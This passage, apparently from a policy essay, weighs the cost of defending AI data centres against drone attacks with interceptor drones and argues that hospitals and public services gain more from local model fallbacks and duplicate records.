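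The objection matters most in a long war, and how much it matters depends on the price of interceptors. Ukraine uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. At $5,000 each, stopping 1,000 attackers would cost $5 million if every shot hit, and radars and crews would add a good deal to that. Crews defending a data centre also can't defend a power station or a block of flats at the same time, and most governments would protect the flats first.

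Fallbacks avoid this contest, because a hospital's local model keeps working however many drones an attacker sends at a distant data centre. They also help after ordinary software faults, which are far more common than attacks. Public money for hospitals, benefits offices and emergency services is therefore best spent first on fallbacks, then on second copies of essential records. Governments could leave the companies that own the buildings to pay most of the cost of nets, guards and duplicate equipment. They could decide on air defences as they would for any other target, by how many people would suffer if it were lost.
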